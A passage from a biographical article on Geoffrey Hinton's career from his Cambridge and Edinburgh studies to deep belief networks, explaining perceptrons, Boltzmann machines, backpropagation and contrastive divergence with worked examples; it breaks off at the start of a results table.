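# Geoffrey Hinton's career: from an Edinburgh PhD to the Nobel Prize in Physics

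## Cambridge, Edinburgh and Sussex, 1967 to 1978

Geoffrey Hinton (born 6 December 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist who trained as a psychologist. Since the early 1970s he has worked on neural networks, the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). According to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton* profile, he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield and the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun.

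Much of the story of Hinton's early years comes from interviews he gave some fifty years later. A school friend came into class one day talking about holograms, which were then new. A hologram spreads an image over the whole plate, so a broken-off piece still yields the entire picture. The friend had picked up from the psychologist Karl Lashley the idea that the brain might spread its memories over many nerve cells in the same way. Hinton dated this conversation to about 1965 in the Nobel Foundation's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024) and to 1966 when he talked to Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning*. He has been interested in how the brain works ever since. He also grew up in a family of researchers, and he told the Nobel interviewer he knew early on that he had to be "a successful academic or a failure".

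Hinton began studying physics, chemistry and physiology at Cambridge in 1967. The physiology course was supposed to end with the central nervous system, but it taught how an electrical pulse travels along a nerve fibre, which "wasn't what I meant by how it worked", he told Mitchell. He switched to philosophy, found it even less useful, and then moved to psychology, receiving his BA in 1970. He then became a carpenter, but after about nine months he met one so much better than himself that academic life looked easier.

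In a 2024 interview with the University of Edinburgh, Hinton described working as a research assistant on a study of language in three- to five-year-olds, meant to test Noam Chomsky's theory that grammar is innate. The children wore small radio microphones at home, and the project collected about a sixth of a million utterances, which nobody knew how to analyse.

### Units, weights and what a perceptron cannot do

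When Hinton arrived in Edinburgh in 1972, "AI" meant what people now call symbolic AI, in which programs reason with explicit symbols by following rules that people wrote. Such a program might contain the statement that one block stands on another, and a rule to clear the top block before lifting the lower one.

A neural network is made of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, rather than statements. Each unit multiplies the activity arriving along each connection by the strength of that connection, called its weight, and adds up the results. The total determines how active the unit becomes. The weights determine what the network does, and learning means changing them. A task specifies what goes in at the input units and what should come out at the output units. Any units in between are called hidden units, and the data don't specify what they should do.

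The distributed representation is the counterpart here of the hologram idea. Slides from a University of Toronto course define it as a many-to-many relationship in which many units represent each concept and each unit helps represent many concepts.

The best-known neural network of the 1960s was the perceptron, developed by the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In its standard form, hand-made feature detectors feed a single decision unit, and only the weights into that unit change during learning (Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*). Rosenblatt's learning procedure was guaranteed to find a set of weights that solved the problem if one existed. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for many problems no such weights exist.

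The smallest case needs two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. The unit should output 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. It has weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold t, and it outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least t. The four possible inputs then impose four conditions:

- both inputs 1, output 1: w₁ + w₂ ≥ t
- both inputs 0, output 1: 0 ≥ t
- only the first input 1, output 0: w₁ < t
- only the second input 1, output 0: w₂ < t

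Adding the first two gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t, and adding the last two gives w₁ + w₂ < 2t, so no choice of numbers satisfies both. The lecture *What perceptrons cant do* also points this out.

Two hidden units solve this problem. One switches on when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5, which happens only if both inputs are 1. The other switches on when −x₁ − x₂ is at least −0.5, which happens only if both are 0. An output unit that switches on when either hidden unit is on computes equality correctly in all four cases.

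The 1969 result therefore applies only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. It does not show that deeper networks cannot perform such tasks or learn them. However, a person who understood the problem chose the weights in the two-unit solution, and Minsky and Papert knew of no procedure that would find them. In the University of Edinburgh interview, Hinton suggested that they had in mind a procedure with a guarantee like Rosenblatt's. Nobody ever found one. Backpropagation, the method that came into use in the 1980s, finds good solutions without such a guarantee. As Hinton remembers it, nearly everyone at Edinburgh took the book as proof that neural networks were a waste of time.

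### Edinburgh

Edinburgh had what Hinton calls the only well-funded AI centre in Britain. Donald Michie, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins had set up its Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1967. Longuet-Higgins was an eminent theoretical chemist who had turned to the study of the mind at about forty. His work on neural memory drew Hinton to Edinburgh.

David Willshaw, who took his PhD under Longuet-Higgins, told the University of Edinburgh (2024) about the main product of that work, the associative net. The net is a grid of switches, all off at first, with input lines running across it and output lines running down. Storing a pair of patterns turns on every switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. When the first pattern is activated again, each output line counts the active inputs that reach it through an "on" switch. The output lines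 that every active input reaches form the second pattern. One grid can store many pairs, each using many switches, and errors appear only as the grid fills up. Hinton thinks Willshaw has had too little credit for this. Hopfield's better-known memory network came about ten years later, and Hinton has remarked that if Hopfield's had come first, Willshaw's could have been seen as an improvement on it.

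By the time Hinton arrived, Longuet-Higgins was giving up on this work. He had been impressed by Terry Winograd's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which described a program that carried out English instructions about coloured blocks in a simulated world. Researchers at the time took that as proof of understanding. According to Hinton, Longuet-Higgins's taste for clean mathematics and dislike of probabilities also played a part.

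Hinton and Longuet-Higgins, his supervisor, argued for years. Hinton would promise to switch to symbolic AI if his networks were not working in six months, then ask for another six. He now believes that he survived as a student only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society, which would have made it embarrassing to throw him out. In the acknowledgements of his thesis, however, which are the only document from the time, Hinton thanked Longuet-Higgins, who "tirelessly supervised the work". He also told Mitchell that his supervisor was very helpful in the end.

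Hinton found earlier support from Steve Isard, in effect a postdoctoral researcher with Longuet-Higgins, who became a second adviser, and from Aaron Sloman, a visiting fellow from Sussex, who took the work seriously. Hinton had first wanted to build LUDWIG, a Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar, named partly after Wittgenstein and meant to challenge the same Chomskyan theory as the child-language project. Isard suggested trying something simpler first, such as handwritten characters. Early on, Hinton also extended Rosenblatt's guarantee for perceptrons to units with more than two states and wrote a paper about it, but while looking for references he found the proof already in a textbook by Nils Nilsson.

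In his first talk to the research group, in 1973, Hinton answered a taunt from fellow students, who kept telling him that neural networks could not do recursion, in which a procedure calls itself partway through. Suppose a program draws a capital I as "a T, then a stroke along the bottom". It has to pause the I, use the same procedure to draw the T, and then return to the I where it left off. An ordinary program does this by keeping a list of unfinished jobs. A network seemed to need a fresh copy of its units for every interrupted job, which Hinton thought biologically absurd.

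His solution was a short-term associative memory, held in weights that changed quickly. Groups of units represented the letter, its size, position and orientation, and the step reached in drawing it. Another group served as a counter of unfinished jobs. As the network ran, the memory linked whatever states were active together, including the counter's. To return to an interrupted job, the network lowered the counter by one and set the other groups to a neutral "don't know" state. The memory then used the counter to restore the other groups' earlier states, and drawing resumed at the next step. Hinton had to specify what every group should do at every moment, because he had no way to train hidden units.

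All this ran on a computer that about 40 people shared. It had 64 kilobytes of memory when he arrived and, he thinks, 192 by the time of the recursion program, with two megabytes more on disk. The audience was baffled that he would use neurons for recursion, which was easy in POP-2, the department's programming language. Hinton never published the work, so for now his own account is the only evidence for it. He said in 2024 that he had found the old printout and meant to program it again.

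In the same year the applied mathematician James Lighthill delivered a damning review of AI, and money for basic research in the field soon dried up in Britain, according to *Brain boxes*, a history from the Royal Society's archives (Bushell, 2025). Longuet-Higgins chose not to defend the department, which cannot have helped his relations with Michie. In 1974 Longuet-Higgins left for the University of Sussex, and Hinton, Isard and another student, Mark Steedman, went too. Hinton has since said that he basically agrees with Lighthill, who argued that symbolic methods would take impossibly long on real problems and had some sympathy for the study of the brain.

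### The thesis: settling on an interpretation

In *Relaxation and Its Role in Vision* (1977), Hinton addressed the problem of ambiguity. A handwritten mark may be an h or a distorted n, and a reader can often decide by looking at its neighbours, but these may be just as ambiguous. A program can try complete combinations of interpretations one at a time, but the number of combinations generally grows exponentially with the number of hypotheses, and the search keeps repeating the same local work. Hinton proposed considering all the hypotheses at once and provisionally accepting each to some degree.

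Every hypothesis has a "supposition value" between 0 and 1, starting at 0, and a preference, a number for how much it is worth including. Logical relations become inequalities between the values. "P or Q" means the two values must add up to at least 1, "not both" means they must add up to at most 1, and "P requires Q" means P's value may not exceed Q's. The program then adjusts all the values together in repeated rounds. In each round, the preferences push values up gently, while any violated inequality pushes them back towards satisfying it. Hinton called this process relaxation. At the end, the best consistent set of hypotheses should have values near 1 and the rest near 0.

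Take hypothesis A, that a mark is an h, and hypothesis B, that the same mark is an n, under a "not both" constraint. Suppose that each round adds 0.2 to A and 0.1 to B, and that if the values at the start of the round total more than 1, it also takes half the excess off each. No value may pass 1. (The numbers are for illustration.)

| Round | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
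| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| eventually | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both rise until they conflict, and then the stronger pushes the weaker down. B stops at 0.2, however, because there its own push exactly balances the constraint. The same problem arises in the thesis, which handles it by weakening the preferences in stages. With pushes a quarter as large, B would stop at 0.05. Late in the run, a further small force drives values above one half towards 1 and values below it towards 0, bringing B down to 0. Hinton's main program ran for 50 rounds and applied this last force in the final 20.

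Because the constraints and the total score are linear, the process cannot get stuck at a local optimum, but it can still settle on a meaningless compromise. If three equally attractive hypotheses exclude one another in pairs, giving each a value of one half breaks no constraint and scores 1½, while accepting just one hypothesis scores 1. Adding the constraint that the three values sum to at most 1 fixes this case. Hinton left some problems unsolved, including how to make the method choose between two equally good interpretations.

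Hinton tested the program on drawings of overlapping transparent rectangles, in which it had to find the best puppet, meaning the one with the most properly formed joints. A complete puppet had fifteen parts. The program could handle missing limbs, stray rectangles and an upside-down puppet. In one picture, a single rectangle could be a neck, an upper arm, a thigh, a lower arm or a calf. The program correctly chose the thigh, although other readings offered more possible joints locally. Hinton acknowledged that a conventional search would probably have been faster on examples this small, but his method appealed to him because every value and every constraint could have its own processor, all working at once.

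The method also labelled the edges in line drawings of solid objects, and a more ambitious program, SETTLE, used it to control chains of inference. In one example, SETTLE accepted a few claims about a family, including that a certain person was female. Further claims gave that person a female spouse and a child. This clashed with SETTLE's rule that spouses are of opposite sex, so it dropped the original claim and inferred that the person was male. Hinton also tried to use SETTLE on pictures of letters, but ran into problems that he had not solved when he submitted his thesis.

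These programs do not learn. Hinton wrote the constraints and chose the preferences by hand, and the hypotheses are explicit symbols of the kind his department favoured. He even mentions perceptrons in the thesis as an example of "futile efforts" by people who neglect the question of representation. That is hard to reconcile with the later picture of a student who refused to compromise on neural networks, and it suggests that the years of argument had some effect on him. The programs do compute in the same way as a neural network, with many simple elements adjusting to one another in parallel until they settle, and Hinton soon returned to that idea in the Boltzmann machine.

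### Sussex

Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) gives 1972 to 1975 for his studies at Edinburgh, though he spent the last part of them in Sussex. His thesis is dated 1977, and Edinburgh awarded the degree in 1978. From January 1976 to September 1978, he worked with Sloman as a research fellow in the Cognitive Studies Program at Sussex. He told Mitchell that he spent five years as Longuet-Higgins's student, presumably counting up to the finished thesis.

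He also told Mitchell that after finishing his PhD he dropped out again and taught unpaid for a few months at a free school in London for troubled inner-city children, before deciding once more that academia might be easier. His CV has no gap for this after 1977. The teaching fits better in the months between the end of his studies and the start of the fellowship, and he said in the same interview that he was still finishing his PhD when he had the Sussex job.

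In about 1975, Longuet-Higgins was stuck on a program for analysing music and came to Hinton's office to talk it through. Hinton suggested a function that returned two results. Longuet-Higgins was amazed and asked, "How come you can do this and you can't do anything else?"

Hinton recalls that Britain then had a single faculty post in AI, a shortage he blames on the Lighthill report. Isard applied for the post and failed; Hinton has named both Harry Barrow and Alan Bundy as the person who got it. Steedman had to take a job in psychology. Hinton applied for positions in the United States, and in October 1978 he started as a visiting scholar at the University of California, San Diego.

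## San Diego and Carnegie Mellon, 1978 to 1987: two ways to train a network

San Diego was "a huge liberation", Hinton told Mitchell. He thought Britain had room for only one ideology in AI, the symbolic one. The American West Coast was more open, and two psychologists there, Donald Norman and David Rumelhart, thought neural networks worth considering. Hinton got on very well with Rumelhart. He also invited Terrence Sejnowski, who had studied under John Hopfield, to a conference, and the two became lifelong friends and collaborators.

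Hinton's visiting post ended in September 1980, and according to his CV he spent the next two years at the Medical Research Council's Applied Psychology Unit in Cambridge, England. One project there was for British Telecom, which displayed the load on its switching centres on a twenty-foot-high wall of flaps like those on a railway departure board. Hinton worked out that a single workstation screen could hold the same information if each centre had a two-letter name. To check that an operator could cope, he memorised the names himself, and the tiny type gave him a migraine. The company praised his report but kept the wall, because it impressed visitors and so helped to protect the network managers' funding. From January to June 1982 he was back in San Diego as a visiting assistant professor. He remembers this as coming after the Cambridge job, but the dates in his CV place it during that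 job.

Scott Fahlman, a computer scientist who knew Hinton from workshops, then pushed Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to hire him. When the head of computer science, Nico Habermann, offered him the job, Hinton warned him that he didn't know any computer science, and Habermann replied that they had other people who did. Hinton accepted before anyone mentioned a salary. It was $26,000, which was $10,000 less than the next-lowest-paid professor earned. He started in October 1982 and stayed until June 1987, rising from assistant to associate professor.

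### The Boltzmann machine

In his thesis Hinton had given each hypothesis a value between 0 and 1, and his programs could settle on a meaningless compromise. In 1982 Hopfield described a network whose units are always either on or off. Each connection has the same weight in both directions, and every overall state of the network has an energy:

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ θᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and θᵢ is the threshold of unit i. The first sum counts each pair of units once. If the units stand for hypotheses, a positive weight means two hypotheses support each other, and low energy means the accepted hypotheses fit together well.

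A unit's energy gap is how much lower the total energy is with that unit on than with it off. It equals the sum of the weights from all the units that are on, minus the unit's threshold, so it depends only on the unit's own inputs and threshold. In Hopfield's network, a unit switches on if its gap is positive and off if it is negative, so the energy never rises and the network settles into a minimum. Hopfield used these minima as memories. A partial memory starts the network near one of them, and settling fills in the rest.

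Hinton and Sejnowski wanted to interpret images instead, and for that the nearest minimum may not be good enough. For example, if two units have a weight of 3 between them and thresholds of 1, the energy is −1 with both on, 0 with both off, and 1 with only one on. The best state has both units on, but a network that starts with both off will stay there, because switching on either unit alone raises the energy.

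Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Optimal Perceptual Inference*, got round this by making the units noisy. Whatever its previous state, a unit comes on with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−gap/T))

where T acts like a temperature. In the example, a unit has a gap of 2 if its partner is on and of −1 if its partner is off.

| T | Chance of being on, gap 2 | Chance of being on, gap −1 | Odds of "both on" against "both off" |
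|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 0.02 | 55 to 1 |

The last column applies once the network has run long enough to reach thermal equilibrium. Individual units still flip, but the probability of each overall state has stopped changing and depends only on the state's energy. The odds between two states are exp(energy difference/T). This is the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the machine its name. A cold network strongly favours the better state but takes a long time to escape from the worse one, so the usual procedure is to start hot and cool gradually.

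The noise also helped the network choose between two equally good interpretations, a problem the thesis had left open. People can see the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube, in two different ways. A network with intermediate values would give every hypothesis in both interpretations a value of 0.5, which would not show which hypotheses belong together. Hinton and Sejnowski's network would settle into one complete interpretation and occasionally flip to the other.

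They called their network "a variation of Hopfield's system", and it used his energy function and symmetric weights. The noise came from an algorithm that Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues had published in 1953 for simulating physical systems. A group at Brown University had independently seen the value of this kind of random search. Their network added a way to train hidden units, which Hopfield's lacked.

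The machine's visible units take their states from the data. The machine also needs hidden units, because each weight can only express a relation between two units. For example, no set of weights among three visible units can capture the rule that an even number of them must be on.

The goal of learning is that the network, running freely without data, should produce patterns on its visible units as often as they occur in the data. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, measured the mismatch as

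G = Σ P(V) ln(P(V)/P′(V))

where P(V) is the probability of a visible pattern V in the data and P′(V) its probability in the free-running network. G is zero only if the two match for every pattern. Every weight affects G in a way that depends on all the other weights, so one might expect a complicated rule for reducing it. The rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(pᵢⱼ − p′ᵢⱼ)

where pᵢⱼ is how often units i and j are on together at equilibrium with data on the visible units, p′ᵢⱼ is how often they are on together when the network runs freely, and ε sets the size of the step.

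In the two-unit example at T = 1, the free-running network has both units on 61% of the time. Suppose both are on 80% of the time in the data. With ε = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.61), or about 0.09, from 3 to 3.09. The network then has both on about 63% of the time, and further updates close the remaining gap. The same rule works for a hidden unit, although its state is not given in the data.

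In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) dated the rule to 1983 and described it as a cycle of waking and sleeping. In the waking phase, the network settles with an image on its visible units, and the rule raises the weights between units that are on together. In the sleeping phase, the network generates its own images, and the rule lowers the weights between units that are on together. Learning therefore lowers the energy of states that come from real data and raises the energy of states that the network generates. Because each change depends only on the two units the connection joins, Hinton and Sejnowski were convinced that the brain must work this way.

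Ackley and colleagues tested the rule on a communication problem. Two groups of four visible units are connected to each other only through two hidden units. In every training pattern, one unit in the first group and its counterpart in the second are on. To link the counterparts, the network has to learn a different on-off code for each of the four pairs, and two hidden units allow exactly four codes. It succeeded in all 250 tests.

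The median test took 110 learning cycles. Each cycle required sixteen settlings, eight with data and eight without, and each settling lasted twenty time steps, including the measurement. A network of ten units therefore needed about 35,000 time steps to learn four two-bit codes. With eight units in each group and three hidden units, the network found all eight codes in only 16 of 20 runs, at a median of 1,570 cycles. Ackley and colleagues called the algorithm "very slow". Larger networks with large weights take even longer to reach equilibrium, and learning tends to make weights larger. Seventeen years later, Hinton found a restricted version fast enough to be practical.

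### Backpropagation

Rumelhart came up with the other method, backpropagation, in 1982, according to Liu in *backstory of backpropagation*. Hinton was in San Diego for his second stay that year, and was also working with Rumelhart and James McClelland on the books that became *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP). He was going to be a co-author but withdrew shortly before publication. He told Mitchell that he withdrew because the books were mainly about backpropagation, which he considered a silly idea compared with Boltzmann machines, and added, "That was a mistake."

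He still co-wrote the first three chapters of the first volume, as well as the chapter on backpropagation with Rumelhart and Ronald Williams (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986). His low opinion of the method can't have lasted long, since in a conference paper of the same year he called it the most successful of several learning procedures he had tried.

In the networks that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, described, activity flows in one direction, from the input units through any hidden layers to the output units. A unit with total input x has the output

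y = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

This is the Boltzmann machine's formula at T = 1, but here it gives a definite level of activity instead of a probability. The curve must be smooth because if units could only be on or off, a small change in a weight would usually leave the output unchanged, giving no indication of which direction to adjust the weight.

The error for one training example is E = ½Σ(y − d)², where d is the desired output and the sum runs over the output units. Write δ for the rate at which E changes as a unit's total input changes. For an output unit, calculus gives δ = (y − d)y(1 − y). A hidden unit has no desired output, but it affects the error only through the units it feeds, so its δ follows from theirs:

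δᵢ = yᵢ(1 − yᵢ) Σⱼ wⱼᵢδⱼ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight from hidden unit i to unit j in the next layer. The calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. Each weight from i to j then changes by −εδⱼyᵢ.

For example, a hidden unit might have an output of 0.5 and connect to output unit A with a weight of 2 and to output unit B with a weight of −1. A's output is 0.8 and should be 1, so its δ is −0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.032. B's output is 0.6 and should be 0, so its δ is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. For the hidden unit, the weighted sum is 2 × (−0.032) − 0.144 = −0.208, and multiplying by 0.5 × 0.5 gives a δ of −0.052. The negative sign means that more input to the hidden unit would reduce the error, so weights from active units into it should rise. With ε = 0.1 and an input unit at full activity, the weight rises by 0.0052.

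The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. Unlike a Boltzmann machine, the network doesn't have to settle, which is its main practical advantage. But it needs a desired output for every example, and a quite different kind of signal has to travel backwards through the connections. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that this was not a plausible model of learning in the brain.

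One of their demonstrations was a larger version of the equality problem that defeats a perceptron. Six input units are each on or off, and the output should be on if the pattern is symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, the network had learned a solution with two hidden units. Each had equal and opposite weights on the two sides, so a symmetrical pattern cancelled out. The weights on each side had been set through training rather than by hand, and were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, so only the mirror image of a half-pattern could cancel it exactly.

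The weights can get stuck at values where every small change increases the error, but Rumelhart and colleagues found that this rarely mattered. They had encountered the problem only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more connections let training get past it.

### Family trees

Hinton cared most about his own demonstration, which he described in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). He drew up two family trees of identical shape, one of twelve English people and one of twelve Italians, and expressed them as triples of person, relationship and person, such as "Colin has-aunt Jennifer". The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third. The twelve relationships, from father to niece, gave 104 cases. A case with two correct answers, such as Colin's two aunts, counted once.

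Each person and each relationship had its own input unit, so the input did not show which people were alike. The 24 person units fed only six hidden units, and the twelve relationship units fed another six. Both groups of six fed a central layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each person. With so few hidden units, the network had to represent people as patterns of shared features.

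Hinton trained the network on 100 of the cases, going through them 1,500 times, and tested it on the other four. He did this twice from different random starting weights, and the network got all four right in one run and three in the other. The *Nature* paper mentions only the perfect score. Eight test answers is a very small sample, and the matching trees made the task easier, since what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. Still, with 24 people to choose from, luck can't plausibly explain seven correct answers. The network also couldn't have relied on simple associations between people, because the first person in each test case had never appeared with the correct answer in training.

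The hidden units are the more interesting result. Of the six that represented the first person, one mainly separated the English from the Italians. Most of the others ignored nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree had very similar representations. Another unit coded generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. Hinton had supplied none of these features. The network developed them because they make the regularities in the family trees easy to express. For instance, the answer to a question about someone's father must be a person one generation older.

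None of the six units coded the person's sex, which at first surprised Hinton. That information was unnecessary because a relationship such as "aunt" or "nephew" already determines the sex of the answer. A unit in the relationship group did code the answer's sex.

Hinton later told Mitchell that he used 112 examples, 104 for training and eight for testing, but both 1986 papers report 104 examples, 100 for training and four for testing. He called the network a tiny language model because it turns symbols into sets of features and uses them to predict the next symbol, as today's far larger models do. One of the *Nature* referees told him afterwards that the paper was accepted because of this network.

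The *Nature* paper, published on 9 October 1986, lists Rumelhart and Williams at San Diego and Hinton at Carnegie Mellon. Hinton moved to Toronto the following July. Some later accounts misplace the work, including McKinsey's, which puts him at the University of Toronto in 1986.

### Who invented backpropagation

The mathematics behind backpropagation predates this work. Control theorists were working backwards through chains of derivatives by the early 1960s. The online post *Who invented backpropagation?* notes that in 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish master's student, described the efficient general procedure in a thesis on rounding errors, without reference to neural networks. Paul Werbos briefly discussed applying it to neural networks in his 1974 thesis. Liu dates Werbos's idea to 1971 and says that he struggled to publish it until about 1982. Rosenblatt had used the term "back-propagating"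 in 1962, but for a set of rules of thumb that did not work well.

The *Nature* paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with discovering variants independently, but it cites neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos. That omission is at the core of the complaint from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist in Switzerland who has campaigned for years over credit in the field. In 2015 he argued that people who reinvent something must say so once they find out. In April 2020 he attacked the Honda Prize for crediting Hinton with other people's inventions, including backpropagation, and said that Hinton's best-known publications had left out essential earlier work.

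Hinton replied on Reddit within days, and Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reproduced his reply. He wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that the three authors had failed to cite their predecessors because they did not know the history. He called press reports naming him as the inventor "completely wrong". He did claim to have clearly demonstrated that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, which he said made it popular.

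The two men agree that Hinton was not the inventor, and Hinton has conceded that citations were missing. The family-trees experiment gives good support to his narrower claim, because the hidden units developed useful features that nobody had specified. That did not settle the matter for the critics, and the Nobel Prize set off the same argument again, as Wadhwa (2024) describes in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize misses the point*.

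## Toronto, the Gatsby Unit and CIFAR, 1987 to 2012

Hinton became a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto in July 1987. He said he came "partly because CIFAR offered me a fellowship" (Do, 2025, in *Reach 2025*). CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, funds groups of researchers across universities. The fellowship let him do research alongside his teaching.

Politics also pushed him out of the United States. According to *The AI superstars at Google, Facebook, Apple* (Onstad, 2018), Ronald Reagan's interference in Central America troubled Hinton, a socialist. He and his wife Rosalind planned to adopt two children from Latin America and did not want to raise them in a country involved in a war there. He also disliked that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. In *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023), he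 attributed the move partly to Rosalind's loathing of Reagan. All these accounts date from thirty years or more after the move, but they are compatible.

### Out of favour

After the backpropagation paper, Hinton and his colleagues thought they had solved everything. He told Mitchell that they more or less had, but had not realised they needed far more data and computing power. Progress depended on how much a computer could learn overnight, which he told Rothman was "often not much". Large collections of labelled examples were rare, and a big network trained on few examples tends to overfit, memorising them and doing badly on new ones. Yann LeCun, who had spent a postdoctoral year with Hinton in Toronto, got networks to read handwritten digits, but vision researchers replied that this was not real vision.

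Networks with many layers were also hard to train. At each hidden unit, backpropagation multiplies the error signal by y(1 − y), where y is the unit's output. This factor is at most 1/4, so along a chain of five hidden units joined by weights of 1, the signal shrinks to at most 1/1,024 of its original size, and the earliest layers hardly learn.

Critics usually gave a different reason, that training would get trapped in poor local optima. In the University of Edinburgh interview, Hinton complained that people believed this for years without checking whether a stuck network was at a local optimum or on a plateau. Support vector machines, a rival method from the 1990s, avoided this risk because their training had a single best solution. They often did as well as neural networks or better on the small datasets of the time, so choosing them was reasonable.

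Hinton's group went on to develop the mixture of experts (1991), in which several small networks specialise in different kinds of input and another network sets how much each one contributes to the output. The group's wake-sleep algorithm (1995) trains one set of weights to recognise data and another to generate it, with each set supplying the training examples for the other. Hinton also thinks he was the first to introduce variational Bayes, which lets a complicated model learn from estimates of its hidden causes when they cannot be calculated exactly.

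### The Gatsby Unit

In January 1998, Hinde reported in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* that Hinton would return to Britain to head the new Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. The Gatsby Foundation, the charity of David Sainsbury, pledged £10 million over ten years. Sainsbury was science minister by the time the unit opened. The unit was to combine AI, neural networks and statistics in models of how the brain computes.

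Hinton was the Gatsby Unit's founding director from July 1998 to September 2001. He recruited Peter Dayan from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Zoubin Ghahramani from Toronto and Zhaoping Li from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Dayan had co-written the wake-sleep paper with Hinton, and Ghahramani had also published with him. Times Higher Education reported that the unit would employ 100 scientists. It has stayed smaller, and now has about 50 people, including students and support staff, according to the Gatsby Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* page.

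At the launch, Hinton told the journalist Helen Hague that Britain had been a hard place to study how the brain computes because "you had to pretend to be doing something else". The Gatsby money came without pressure for quick applications. His main goal was "an unsupervised learning algorithm that scales", meaning one that could build a model of the world from raw data, without being given the right answers, and still work in large networks. He reckoned existing algorithms would need millions of years to learn what a child learns in its first year. He also thought very intelligent artificial beings were likely, but hundreds of years away.

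In October 2001 Hinton returned to his chair in Toronto, and Dayan succeeded him as director of the Gatsby Unit. Hinton's biography on the University of Toronto website gives no reason for the move, but describes his London years as time spent "setting up" the unit, as if he had gone there to start it and then hand it on.

### A Boltzmann machine that trains quickly

The Boltzmann machine learns without being given right answers, but it has to settle many times before each small change to its weights. The restricted Boltzmann machine has one layer of visible units and one of hidden units, and it avoids most of this work by allowing connections only between the layers. Paul Smolensky of the San Diego group had described the design in 1986 under the name Harmonium.

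When the visible units are set to the data, the hidden units no longer affect one another, so they don't need time to settle. The original Boltzmann machine's formula, with T = 1, gives the probability that each hidden unit turns on. The same formula gives the probabilities for the visible units when the hidden states are known. But the learning rule also depends on how often units are on together when the network runs freely, and measuring that still takes a long run of updates back and forth between the layers.

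Hinton's shortcut, contrastive divergence, stops this run almost as soon as it starts. He worked it out at the Gatsby Unit, and the journal version appeared in 2002:

1. Put a training example on the visible units and switch the hidden units on or off at random, using their probabilities.
2. Use those hidden states to produce a new visible pattern, the reconstruction.
3. Work out the hidden units' probabilities again, this time from the reconstruction.

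Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ from the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ from the reconstruction)

where ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ is how often visible unit i and hidden unit j are on together.

For example, two visible units might connect to one hidden unit with weights of 1, and a training example might have only the first visible unit on. The hidden unit then has a total input of 1, so it comes on with probability 0.73. If it does, the reconstruction might wrongly have only the second visible unit on, which again gives the hidden unit a probability of 0.73. With a learning rate ε of 0.1, the weight from the first visible unit rises by 0.1 × 0.73 to 1.073, and the weight from the second falls by the same amount to 0.927. The next time the hidden unit comes on, it is a little more likely to produce the pattern in the data.

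If the network already models the data perfectly, its reconstructions have the same statistics as the data, and the changes average out to zero. Otherwise, the reconstructions drift towards patterns to which the network assigns too much probability, and the rule makes those patterns less likely. The shortcut is approximate and can miss such patterns when they are far from every training example, but it replaces the long settling with three quick calculations.

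### Deep belief networks

One layer of hidden units can capture only fairly simple regularities. In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh showed how to stack restricted Boltzmann machines into a deep belief network. They tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels square. The training went as follows:

1. Train a restricted Boltzmann machine with the 784 pixels as visible units and 500 hidden units.
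2. Freeze its weights, run every image through it, and treat the resulting hidden activities as a new dataset. Train a second machine on that, again with 500 hidden units.
3. Do the same once more with 2,000 hidden units. This time, add ten visible units for the labels 0 to 9, so that the top machine learns which label goes with which pattern.
4. Fine-tune all the layers together, using a variant of the wake-sleep algorithm.

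To classify a new image, the network passes it up to the top machine, which finds the label that fits best. Each layer learns regularities among the features found by the layer below. Hinton and his co-authors proved that, under certain conditions, adding a layer raises a lower bound on the probability the model gives the training data. Their network did not meet all of these conditions, so the proof motivated the method but did not guarantee that each new layer would raise the bound.

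Before fine-tuning, the network got about 2.5% of the test digits wrong. Afterwards it compared with other methods like this:

| Method | Test error |
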